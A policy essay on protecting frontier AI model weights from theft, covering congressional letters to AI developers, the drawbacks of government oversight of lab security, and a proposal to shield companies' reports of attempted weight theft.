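On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at the companies' model weights, and asked what defences the companies had in place. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing a single advanced model.

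No public source lists failed attempts to steal model weights. Comparing five companies' answers about such attempts could show whether the same attackers were targeting all of them. An answer of "none" would suggest either very good luck or poor detection.

The companies had not responded when Reuters reported the letters, and no reply appears to be public. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, but his party was in the minority, so he couldn't force them to answer. Any reply may be incomplete, judging by an earlier request. In August, Rep. Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. His *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says both companies sent some information but were less open than the members had asked.

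The Republican chairmen who wrote the November report got more from the companies they approached. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer gave them internal records and briefings. The government gave them classified briefings, and they put some of their findings in a classified annex. They were investigating the use of Chinese models, but a committee could ask developers about their weights in the same way and keep the sensitive answers secret. If the developers refused, the committee's majority could issue subpoenas.

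### Reasons to be wary of government

Governments are often slow. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but companies don't have to comply until more than a year later. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". He was criticising the voluntary White House Accord, which he called "no substitute for hard law". Agencies can also set something up within weeks when the president orders it, as they did with Gold Eagle. A law can keep up with new models better if it sets a goal, such as stopping a certain class of attacker, and leaves the technical details to a standard that experts revise.

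When AI developers tell a government about their security weaknesses, its records become another place to steal that information from. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments from American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data. A collection of AI developers' security plans would be a more tempting target, so an agency should inspect the plans on the company's premises where it can and keep as little of the information as possible.

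Security rules also cost small companies proportionally more, because a vetting program or a secure server room costs much the same whether a company has 100 customers or 100 million. California therefore exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from having to publish a security plan. But a start-up with rich investors and few customers could be exempt and still train a model as capable as Claude, which would make it the best target for a thief. The government could instead lower the cost for small developers, for example by paying for their security tests.

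The hardest problem is that officials have aims besides keeping models safe. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in software used by AI developers may want to keep it secret and use it for spying. The government also has disputes with the companies it wants information from. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models before lifting the ban. Hersman sees low trust after that episode as an obstacle to cooperation.

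A company in Anthropic's position might reasonably hesitate to tell the same government that an intruder had come close to its weights, because officials could use the news to justify another restriction. The 2015 Act limits how agencies may use the threat indicators companies send them, including for regulation, but Congress didn't write it with control over the release of AI models in mind. Congress could extend those limits to reports of attempted weight theft, with exceptions for emergencies, so that companies could report a near miss without risking their permission to sell a product.
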